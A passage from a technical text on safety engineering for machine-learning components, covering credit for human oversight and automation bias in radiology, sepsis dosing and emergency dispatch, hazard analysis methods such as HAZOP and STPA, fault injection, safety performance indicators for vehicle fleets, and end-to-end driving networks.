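Many learned components work with a person instead of a software planner. For example, software may mark suspicious areas on an X-ray for a radiologist, or steer a car while a driver supervises. If the person can catch some of the component's errors, engineers can accept a higher error rate from the component, which they call taking credit for the person.

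AMLAS allows credit for human oversight when setting safety requirements for a machine-learning component. For a cancer-screening system, Hawkins and colleagues expect the limits on missed and false diagnoses to depend partly on how closely clinicians check the output. They also want the allocation of safety requirements to reflect automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. They give no method for calculating either adjustment.

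### What the credit is worth

Suppose a hospital's software flags suspected tumours on X-rays. It misses 10% of tumours, and a radiologist working alone misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 5% of 10%, or 0.5% of all tumours, are missed by both. A hospital that tolerates missing 0.5% could therefore accept this software if a radiologist also checks the X-rays. Without the radiologist, it would need software that misses no more than 0.5%.

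But if the radiologist misses 30% of the tumours that the software does not flag, together they miss 3% of all tumours, six times what the hospital tolerates. To meet the hospital's 0.5% limit, the software could miss only 1 tumour in 60.

Analysts can also take credit for a human operator when they rate the risk. In Qualcomm's motorway example, the ISO 26262 analysis assigned no integrity level because the driver remained responsible. In the taxiway example, Pai can treat a failed alert as minor because the pilot is the primary barrier. For large aircraft, the limit for the next more severe category is about 100 times stricter.

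The pilot influences that rating but does not appear in the fault tree, so nobody has to estimate how often pilots miss signs. Pai describes the alert as a warning for a distracted crew, so it matters most when the primary barrier has already failed. If pilots miss 1 sign in 1,000, the alert fails for 2 in 10,000, and these failures are independent, both fail at 2 signs in 10 million. But if low sun hides some signs from both pilot and camera, the alert might fail for 10% of the signs that pilots miss. Both would then fail at 1 sign in 10,000, 500 times as often, and the alert would still meet its requirement.

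The credit depends on the person examining the case independently, noticing the component's error and having time to correct it, even after months in which the component has nearly always been right.

### An independent look

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks features on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. If the reader and the software search the images separately, the probability that both miss a feature is:

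P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures the extent to which the same cases are difficult for both. It is zero if their errors are independent. In the hospital example, it is 2.5 percentage points, the difference between 3% and 0.5%.

A radiologist who never saw the software's output could produce that result. The tumours the software misses may also be harder for people to spot, so that the radiologist misses 30% of them, 2.2% of the others and 5% overall. The first premise would then be true, but the credit would still be wrong.

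Strigini and colleagues point out that software could be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers people find hardest, even if it did much worse on most others. Such software would fail a requirement on average recall. A separate requirement for tumours that radiologists tend to miss would be better.

Research on human-AI teams often assumes independence between people and models. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) uses a form of this assumption and explains that it can fail when people and models share weaknesses, such as poor performance on a particular group of patients. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the model sees the other's output first.

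After seeing the output, even a perfectly rational radiologist will treat flagged and unflagged images differently. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best strategy is to use two thresholds, one when there is an alert and another when there is none. Suppose 1 woman in 100 has cancer, and the software flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women. A flagged woman has a 1 in 12 chance of cancer, and an unflagged woman has about a 1 in 900 chance. A faint shadow that justifies further tests in the first woman may not justify them in the second. A careful radiologist will therefore still miss more of the unflagged cancers.

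### Noticing the error

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes omission errors, where people using an automated aid fail to act because it did not prompt them, from commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment that tested mainly for omission errors. Twenty readers used the software to examine 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The software failed to mark the cancer correctly in 20 of those 30, and the readers caught only 52% of the cancers on average. A second group of 19 readers saw the same images without the software and did significantly better, especially on the cancers that it failed to mark. The researchers planned the second study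 only after seeing the surprising results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random.

The readers had been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, so a written procedure does not guarantee an independent look. *The message matters* reports the same pattern in later experiments. When the software fails to mark a cancer, people are more likely to miss it than they would be with no software.

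*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on commission errors in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't apply directly to a real product.

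Reliance on AI varies between groups, so an engineer can't use a general figure for automation bias from the literature in a fault tree. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement.

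### Unsafe doses in sepsis

A doctor decides whether to follow the doses that the AI Clinician recommends for sepsis. In their AMLAS-based safety work, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often clinicians had made each one in past intensive-care records.

| Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it when the situation arose |
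|---|---|
| No blood-pressure drugs and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| The maximum dose of blood-pressure drugs for a patient with high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with low blood pressure who probably lacks fluid | 53.8% |
| The maximum dose of fluid for a patient who has already accumulated a lot | 37.4% |

The team retrained the model with a penalty for these decisions. Clinicians had made them at 2.2% of decision points, and the retrained model recommended them at 1.9%. The team left bedside testing for later.

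The table suggests that how much engineers rely on a doctor as a safeguard should depend on the hazard. A doctor who would have withheld treatment is unlikely to object when the software recommends withholding it. Engineers could reasonably expect doctors to catch an overdose of blood-pressure drugs, but they should not rely much on doctors to catch undertreatment. Some of the "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, for instance when a patient was fairly well or near the end of life. If so, the hazard definitions need more work before anyone uses them as requirements.

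*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) later tested how well doctors catch unsafe advice. In a simulated ward, 38 doctors each treated six patients. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation that the researchers had invented, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

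The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a second opinion. If engineers used these figures, they would assume that a doctor reduces the rate of unsafe treatment by a factor of 6, or 12 with a senior colleague available. In the X-ray example, assuming independence gave a factor of 20.

Even these factors are probably optimistic. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and everyone had to commit to a dose before seeing the advice, which guaranteed an independent assessment. After an unsafe recommendation, the doctors spent more time looking at the AI's screen but no more time looking at the patient's chart or monitor. Two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted unsafe advice when an actor playing the nurse argued for it.

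The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, the doctors would stop about 17 of those and 284 safe ones. Some of these refusals may reflect reasonable disagreement, since nobody knows the ideal dose for each patient.

### Time to act

In Pai's example, the pilot has 3 seconds to react to the alert. At 30 knots, a distracted pilot who takes 4 seconds will stop 15 metres too far along. The 3-second limit is a requirement on the pilot, just as the miss rate is a requirement on the network, but none of Pai's ten requirements covers it.

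A supervising driver can have far less time. In the earlier example of a child stepping out 30 metres ahead of the town car, the car must be braking hard within 1.17 seconds. Its automated system, when it works, takes 1 second. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has less than 0.2 seconds left, which is too short for anyone to react. To be an effective backup, the driver would have to brake for every child without waiting for the car, and would then be doing most of the driving.

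This premise is the easiest to check, because engineers can calculate the time available for each hazard. If a person would have too little time to respond to a hazard, engineers should not count on that person as a safeguard against it.

### An aid that is usually right

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong one. In a hospital, they might see thousands. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 X-rays a year, 40 of which show tumours. Software that misses 10% of tumours will miss four a year. If a new version misses only 1%, the radiologist will encounter a missed tumour about once every two and a half years, and will have to find it among thousands of images that the software correctly left unflagged.

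Better software can therefore bring less benefit than its test results suggest. If an upgrade cuts the share of tumours the software misses from 10% to 5%, but the radiologist comes to trust it more and misses 60% of unflagged tumours instead of 30%, the two together still miss 3% of all tumours.

There is little direct evidence for or against this premise. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study attended a single session with the test images, and the doctors in the sepsis simulation took part for about an hour, so neither experiment could show how people behave after a year with the same aid.

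### Alerts that dispatchers ignored

Operators can also trust a component too little. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at the emergency call centre in Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's words and explain how to give chest compressions. A model analysed the calls and could display an alert when it detected signs of a cardiac arrest.

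Over 16 months, the model processed 169,049 calls and identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5%. Whenever the model suspected an arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. After exclusions, the comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert came about 20 seconds earlier.

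Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests even though the screen showed a correct alert. About 82% of the alerts they saw were false, which may well be why they ignored some true ones. The trial did not test that explanation, and Blomberg and colleagues also regret not training the dispatchers more.

The model raised no alert in 97.4% of calls without a cardiac arrest, but only 0.7% of all calls involved an arrest, so false alerts still far outnumbered true ones. For half of the alerts to be true at the same recall, the model would have to raise no alert in about 99.4% of calls without an arrest. A limit on false alerts is therefore a safety requirement whenever a person decides whether to act on the alerts.

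The emergency service could instead tell dispatchers to act on every alert. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have led to 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%, and 54 more recognised arrests, or about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. A service might find this acceptable, but it has to decide before anyone can set the model's threshold sensibly.

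The 3% miss rate with the X-ray software also assumes that the radiologist acts on every correct flag. If the radiologist dismisses 2% of them, the hospital misses another 1.8% of tumours, for a total of 4.8%, which is only slightly below the 5% the radiologist missed alone.

The trial did not measure omission errors. Blomberg and colleagues randomised only calls that the model flagged as suspected cardiac arrests, so they could not measure whether dispatchers became less attentive when it did not flag a call.

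### What two health-technology makers left out

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two manufacturers through three one-hour workshops with each. One makes software that acts as the second reader of a mammogram. The other predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care, so that its staff can coach them.

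Both companies understood the idea of starting from the whole system, but neither explicitly derived its ML safety requirements from system hazards. They judged safety mainly by performance metrics. Human oversight works differently in each product, and model metrics do not reflect this. A second reader's value depends on whether it misses the same cancers as the first. The coaches contact only patients whom the model selects, so they cannot correct its misses.

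Laher and colleagues also found that AMLAS does not specify where clinicians should take part, does not explicitly involve the hospital in deployment, and has no stage after deployment. These gaps matter for human credit because the hospital controls workload, staffing and the order in which people see the images. The manufacturer's assumption that a radiologist will look carefully therefore depends on the hospital providing enough time.

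The NHS addressed some of this in its 2023 *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider safety requirements for automation bias, situational awareness and how people and machines work together, and should agree with hospitals who monitors the model. The guidance also lists six points in AMLAS where clinicians should contribute. But it contains no example of a requirement for automation bias, and it treats trust and explainability as "soft constraints", which developers may have to judge largely by qualitative criteria. Explanations may not help much with unsafe advice, since doctors in the sepsis simulation paid no more attention to them when the recommendation was unsafe.

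### A requirement on the pair

Instead of assuming how the person behaves, engineers could write requirements on the person and the component together. For the X-ray software, these might be:

- A radiologist using the software shall miss no more than 2% of tumours.
- The radiologist shall miss no more than 1% of the tumours that the software flags.
- The radiologist shall miss no more than 10% of the tumours that it does not flag.
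- These limits shall hold at the hospital's normal workload, after at least six months of use.

If the software misses 10% of tumours, the second and third limits allow 0.9% and 1% of all tumours to be missed, so together they satisfy the first limit. The second and third limits also help the hospital find the cause of a problem. Too many misses among flagged tumours would suggest that false alarms have reduced the radiologist's trust in the software, while too many among unflagged ones would suggest automation bias or weaknesses shared by the radiologist and the software.

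Testers need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the output to tell those last two apart. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. An overall average can hide such changes. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) warns that common assessment methods may miss cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse.

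The third limit takes the most data. As with the stop signs, testers need at least 29 cases without a miss, and here each case must be a tumour the software left unflagged. The software leaves one tumour in ten unflagged, so they need about 290 tumours. If 8 X-rays in 1,000 show a tumour, the hospital needs about 36,000 X-rays. A test set with extra tumours would be much smaller, but Strigini and colleagues caution that readers may behave differently when cancers are unusually common.

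The hospital could also require radiologists to record a decision before the software reveals its marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that this order reduced total misses without increasing false alarms. However, people missed 11% of the cancers that the software marked correctly, compared with 6% when they saw the marks from the start. If software marks 90% of cancers correctly, those 5 percentage points amount to 4.5% of all cancers, and misses among the unmarked 10% would have to fall by 45 percentage points to compensate. Whether the new order is safer therefore depends on how often the hospital's own software marks cancers correctly.

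## Finding unstated assumptions and checking them in service

The town car had no limit on blackouts because nobody had asked how long a miss could last. Engineers have several methods to raise such questions before release, and the connection between the car's detector and its tracker is small enough to try each method on. The detector sends the tracker a list of objects 20 times a second, with the time of the image and each object's position, label and confidence score. The tracker accepts an object after 6 detections in 8 images and deletes it after 10 images without a detection.

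### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a plant into nodes, such as a pump or a pipe, and lists attributes of each, such as flow or pressure. They then combine every attribute with guide words like "no", "more", "part of" and "late". Each combination that makes sense, such as "no flow", is a deviation from the design. The team asks what could cause each deviation, what harm could follow and how to prevent that harm.

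For the detector's lists, a HAZOP might produce these deviations:

| Guide word and attribute | Deviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No + object | One list omits the child | The tracker bridges the gap |
| More + duration of a miss | Ten lists in a row omit her | The tracker deletes her |
| Other than + label | Her label changes to "other" | The software may discard her earlier positions |
| Part of + list | In a crowd, the list holds only the first 50 people | The planner treats the others' places as free |
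| Late + list | The list arrives 300 milliseconds after the image | The tracker places everyone 4 metres too far away |

The blackout appears in this table only because the team chose the duration of a miss as an attribute. A team that copied its attributes from the message format would have position, label, confidence and time. It could easily overlook duration, which describes a series of lists rather than a single one.

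Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapt HAZOP to machine learning. Their version, HILLS, applies it separately to the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. It adds guide words such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label.

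One case study analysed an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. At the system level, the robot could drift off course in a current if the camera's data stopped reaching the classifier. The remedies included a second, acoustic guidance system and keeping a safe distance when uncertain. The analysis traced low accuracy to labelling mistakes at the development level, and wrong outputs to unsuitable network settings at the innermost level.

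Most of what HILLS adds concerns why a model makes errors, but the blackout problem comes from how the tracker handles them. The published tables separate a transient loss of camera data from a permanent one but set no limit on how long a transient loss may last. One remedy is to keep the classifier's accuracy or reliability for critical objects above "X". If X were a minimum recall, the flickering detector and the blackout detector would both pass or both fail.

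Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective. Their method links causes across the three levels only if the experts happen to use matching words. The probabilities in their example are illustrative.

A hazard analysis that starts from the known weaknesses of neural networks can also overlook how long a miss lasts. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) analyses a perception module that passes its results to a planner, and derives one hazard from each of five weaknesses, such as poor generalisation and slow processing. One hazard concerns late results, but none concerns the duration of a miss.

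### Working back from the brakes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the system's actions. Engineers first name the harm they want to prevent and draw the control loop, which here runs from the detector through the tracker and planner to the brakes and back through the camera. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. The planner might not brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake too late or stop braking too soon.

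For each unsafe command, engineers ask what the controller's data indicated about the world, and why. Suppose the planner releases the brakes too soon because its data indicated that the road was clear. The tracker had deleted the child after she was missing from ten of the detector's lists in a row. Those lists would look the same whether she had left the road or the detector had failed to detect her. The tracker's rule is safe only if the detector never misses a visible pedestrian for that long.

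Engineers using STPA consider how long a miss lasts, even if nobody has listed duration as an attribute, because they check whether braking stops too soon. The analysis also leaves open which component to change. They could limit the detector's misses, make the tracker keep objects for longer while the car is braking, or keep the brakes on until another sensor confirms that the road is clear.

The analysis is limited by how well the engineers know the software. A diagram of Uber's car with an arrow from "detector" to "prediction" would not show that changing an object's label erased its history, so somebody had to know that rule or look it up. STPA also does not estimate how often the detector will lose a pedestrian. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain, which matters if the people who know the code are not safety specialists.

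### Feeding the planner permitted errors

Fault injection uses the actual tracker and planner, so it does not depend on anyone describing them correctly. Engineers take a simulated or recorded scene, alter the list of objects and watch what the car does. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) defines each fault by the variable to alter, the size of the error, the event that triggers it and how long it lasts. For the town car, engineers could delete the child from the list for half a second, starting when the brakes reach full force.

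The altered lists can expose an unstated assumption only if they meet every written requirement. A recall of 90% allows 20 misses in 200 images, and the result depends on where engineers put them. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would occur about once in 70 million sets of five two-second recordings of 40 images each. Engineers can instead put ten consecutive misses in one recording and try every possible position in 31 tests.

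Shorter gaps can also cause a collision if they occur when the child first appears. If the detector finds her at once, the car stops only 2.3 metres short of her. If the detector misses her in the first four images, the car travels another 2.8 metres and hits her at about 9 km/h. The car can therefore tolerate no more than three misses at that point. A requirement based only on the tracker's deletion rule would be too weak, because it would allow up to nine misses in a row.

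In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected errors into the information passing from perception to control in a simulated car. The car had to cross a junction through a gap between five vehicles that had the right of way. They ran 9,661 simulations with injected errors and 8,695 without. About 1 in 100 of the simulations without injected errors ended in a collision.

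| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times, which could be chance |

Phantoms and delays clearly need limits too, although the ratios apply to one simplified controller at one junction and the injected errors did not have to satisfy any component requirement.

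The experiment included almost no blackouts of intermediate length. An error either lasted for the whole run or was redrawn at random every 14.5 milliseconds. Even at 50%, the highest probability tested, a half-second miss would require 35 consecutive draws to produce a miss, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. To find the longest tolerable miss, an engineer has to set the duration directly.

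Injection does not estimate how often a real detector makes a particular error. It also covers only the errors and scenes that somebody thought to program, so it works best after a HAZOP or STPA has identified some to test.

### Do these methods find more than ordinary review?

There is little evidence on this. Qi and colleagues did not compare HILLS with a normal HAZOP or any other kind of review. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies run a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and the company compares the hazards they find with those from its existing techniques. According to the paper, someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

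Researchers have more data on analyses done by language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several results. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses about hazards. Qi and others tested four models on HAZOP, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. ChatGPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may do much better.

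All three figures are a kind of precision. An engineer looking for unstated assumptions needs to know recall, which is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of problems. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, since some failures become known only through incidents.

Siddique's main concern is that a model's list will narrow the engineers' search. Suppose engineers alone would find 60% of the assumptions at an interface, and a model finds 40%. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, together they find 76%. But if the engineers read the model's list first and then find only 30% of what it omits, the total is 58%, slightly worse than without the model. Siddique's paper is theoretical and does not test this on engineers, but the effect is plausible because radiologists have overlooked cancers that their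 software had not marked. Engineers can largely avoid it by finishing their own analysis before they look at the model's. The 76% is probably optimistic in any case, because a model trained on engineers' writing may miss the same assumptions that engineers miss.

The National Academies suggest a simpler check, in which several teams write the requirements independently and compare them. The town car's detector team and tracker team could each write down how long a missed detection may last. If the tracker team writes "under ten images" and the detector team has no entry, the comparison has exposed the tracker team's assumption. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams could have left out the same thing.

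### Keeping the assumption on record

The frameworks already have teams record an assumption or turn it into a derived requirement. A derived requirement is better when one team can meet and test it. For the object lists, the requirement might be that the detector shall not omit a visible, tracked pedestrian from ten consecutive lists. If the detector's developers cannot guarantee this, the assumption stays open and the system engineers must address it.

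An assumption register keeps all of these in one place. Its entry for the half-second miss might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The detector does not lose a tracked pedestrian for ten images in a row |
| Who relies on it | The tracker, which then deletes her, and the planner, which then treats her place as free |
| Who has to make it true | The detector team |
| Evidence | Tests on continuous recordings |
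| When to review it | After any change to the detector, the image rate or the deletion rule |

The last field matters because the assumption depends on two teams' software. If the tracker team shortens the deletion rule to five images to remove phantoms, an unchanged detector may no longer be good enough. The register works only if that team knows the entry exists. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes safety-case software that links measurements directly to assumptions, claims, requirements and evidence. An engineer can use these links to trace a worrying measurement to everything that depends on it.

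Model developers also have to tell system engineers about the model's known weaknesses, in enough detail to make the consequences clear. A small drop in recall for construction workers, as with SMIRK's safety cage, sounds harmless unless the planner's developers also know that a rejected object stays rejected. With that information, system engineers could lower the speed near roadworks, change the rule about rejected objects or send the model back for retraining.

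In Qualcomm's motorway example, periodic sensor checks can miss a position error that grows slowly. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore require the module to continuously compare the car's estimated position with the map. If the module detects more than 3 metres of accumulated drift over 30 seconds, it must alert the driver and slow the car to 10 km/h or less.

### An indicator for half-second misses

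Some assumptions remain untested at release. The National Academies give the example of a detector for unfamiliar objects. Its training data must vary in all the ways that future objects will, which nobody can check in advance.

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A 1% miss rate on one camera is only a metric, because it doesn't show whether 1% is good enough. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to repair the safety case. A monitor built from a weakest assumption, by contrast, stops the vehicle immediately. A single car may have no useful response to an indicator violation, and some violations appear only in the records of a whole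 fleet.

For the town car, the claim could be that the detector loses a tracked, visible pedestrian for half a second no more than once in 250,000 kilometres. The metric would be the number of such losses per kilometre driven.

Counting the losses is the hard part, because nobody labels the images from cars in service. One option is for the car to record an event whenever its lidar continues to follow a pedestrian in the camera's view while ten consecutive detector lists omit her. People could then review the recordings and remove false events, such as those where the lidar was following a bush. The count would still leave out pedestrians whom both sensors lost. If lidar caught only half the losses, a fleet with twice the permitted number would appear to be exactly at the limit.

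Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, avoid this difficulty by working in a simulator, where the true positions are known. They monitor a traffic-cone detector and count an image as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten images, the method updates the confidence in the safety case's claim about the detector. Violations reduce confidence immediately, while a run without violations raises it gradually.

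That indicator would not catch a detector that keeps missing the same object. If three cones are in range and the detector misses the same one every time, it misses a third of the cones in each image, and every image counts as a success. Confidence in the detector would rise even though it never detects that cone. An indicator for half-second misses has to track each object separately.

### How much driving it takes

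One half-second loss doesn't disprove the claim, which allows one per 250,000 kilometres. The developers need a rule that rarely raises an alarm when the fleet's loss rate is within that limit, but nearly always does when the rate is well above it.

If losses occur independently and a fleet should expect *m* of them over some distance, the probability of exactly *k* is given by the Poisson formula:

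e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

Suppose a fleet's true loss rate is ten times the budgeted rate. Over 158,000 kilometres, we would expect 6.3 losses, compared with 0.63 at the budgeted rate. If three losses trigger an alarm, the formula gives a 95% chance of an alarm at the higher rate and under 3% at the budgeted rate.

A rate only twice the budget is much harder to detect. To keep both kinds of mistake to about 5%, the developers need 3.9 million kilometres of driving and an alarm set at 23 losses. The same calculation works for collisions, with Koopman and Kane's example budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. The last column assumes 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day.

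| What the fleet counts | True rate compared with budget | Distance needed | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-second losses | 10 times | 158,000 km | Under a day |
| Half-second losses | 2 times | 3.9 million km | 20 days |
| Collisions | 10 times | 63 million km | 10 months |
| Collisions | 2 times | 1.6 billion km | 21 years |

In UL 4600's terms, the count of half-second losses is a leading indicator, because it can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Collisions are a lagging indicator. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, and the table shows why.

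A leading indicator is useful only if its assumed link to harm is correct. The two budgets above are consistent if one in 400 half-second losses leads to a collision. If the true figure is one in 40, the fleet could stay within its budget for losses and have ten times the permitted collisions. Ratiu and colleagues warn that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. They propose a second layer of indicators, one of which detects collisions that happen without warning from any lower-level indicator. They have not yet tried these indicators on a fleet.

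Losses may also cluster, for example when low sun affects every car in a city on the same evening. An alarm set at three losses could then go off too easily, and the developers would have to count the evening as one event or collect data for longer.

Updates add to the difficulty, because UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version of the component that produced them, so data from an old detector does not automatically count toward a new one. Ten test cars driving a combined 2,000 kilometres a day need 79 days to detect a tenfold excess of half-second losses and more than five years to detect a doubling. If developers release a new detector every month, the cars will never drive far enough with any one version to detect even the tenfold excess reliably.

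## Systems with no boundary between perception and planning

Engineers can allocate a requirement only to a component with its own function, such as detecting pedestrians. In some self-driving cars, a single "end-to-end" network takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration commands. These cars have no separate detector to which engineers could assign a required detection distance or a limit on gaps in detection.

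In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components, which lets assessors analyse a complex system piece by piece. Engineers may be able to identify parts with distinct functions inside an end-to-end network, but that structure emerged from training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. An argument about one part might then no longer hold.

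### What developers did instead

Some developers, however, are building systems without this boundary. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, describes one large network that turns sensor data into the car's next action without explicitly detecting vehicles or road edges. The British company Wayve also trains one network for the whole driving task. Its software is due to enter robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and passenger cars from 2027, according to Zenzic, a British organisation for connected and automated vehicles.

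Waymo keeps some separation between perception and planning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that generates the car's trajectory. Waymo trains them together, so errors in the trajectory also change the encoder. The parts exchange embeddings, which are learned numerical codes, but the system also produces ordinary lists of objects. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many modules it has.

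Safety research has been slower to change. The hazard analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues still assumes a "standard modular pipeline".

### What goes when the interface goes

Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and warns that it can lose critical information, such as how uncertain a detection is. The Tempe crash supports this, because Uber's prediction software discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed. An end-to-end network needs no such rule, so separate teams can't misunderstand each other about one.

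The network can also respond to cues that designers would not have thought to include in an object list. In one of Elluswamy's clips, a Tesla brakes at about 4 m/s² for a spinning car before that car hits a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. This is a single clip that the company chose, but a planner that received only positions and speeds would probably have reacted later.

However, an end-to-end network can have hidden dependencies of its own. Once Uber's engineers knew about the rule that erased an object's history, they could rewrite it. A network that tends to lose track of pedestrians has no explicit rule to rewrite, so its developers have to collect more examples and retrain it, which may change how it behaves elsewhere.

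Some limits of such a system are still visible from outside it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes an open model that outputs a trajectory and a written explanation. By default, the model receives four images from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds. If a passer-by hides a child for half a second, none of those images will show her. The town car's tracker also dropped her after half a second, but its engineers could change that limit. A carmaker could try giving Alpamayo a longer history, but NVIDIA has tested the model only with the default length.

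### Requirements on the whole drive

One option is to keep the requirement whole. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that developers following ISO/PAS 8800 allocate AI-related safety requirements to an "AI system". An end-to-end network could be that system, and the town car's network would then have to meet the original system safety requirement about stopping at crossings. For the tolerable failure rate, Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles used with ISO 21448, including a positive risk balance, in which the safety benefits of automation outweigh any new risks.

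By checking whether the car stops, testers can catch a network that fails to detect pedestrians for a second at a time, even if nobody has anticipated that failure.

To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one serious incident per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres), according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is strong evidence about the cars that drove those miles, but Waymo kept retraining its models along the way, and no company can collect that much evidence again before each release.

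Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of building an end-to-end system, because a network can do very well on recorded data and still drive badly. Tesla trained a second network to generate video for all eight cameras in response to the car's steering and braking. It uses this network to replay old failures with new software, but the results are only as reliable as the generated video.

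Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving from the same foundation model. The critic is supposed to keep the driver from evaluating itself, but because both come from the same model, they could miss the same things. If the foundation model represents people lying in the road poorly, the driver might not stop for one and the critic might not flag the error.

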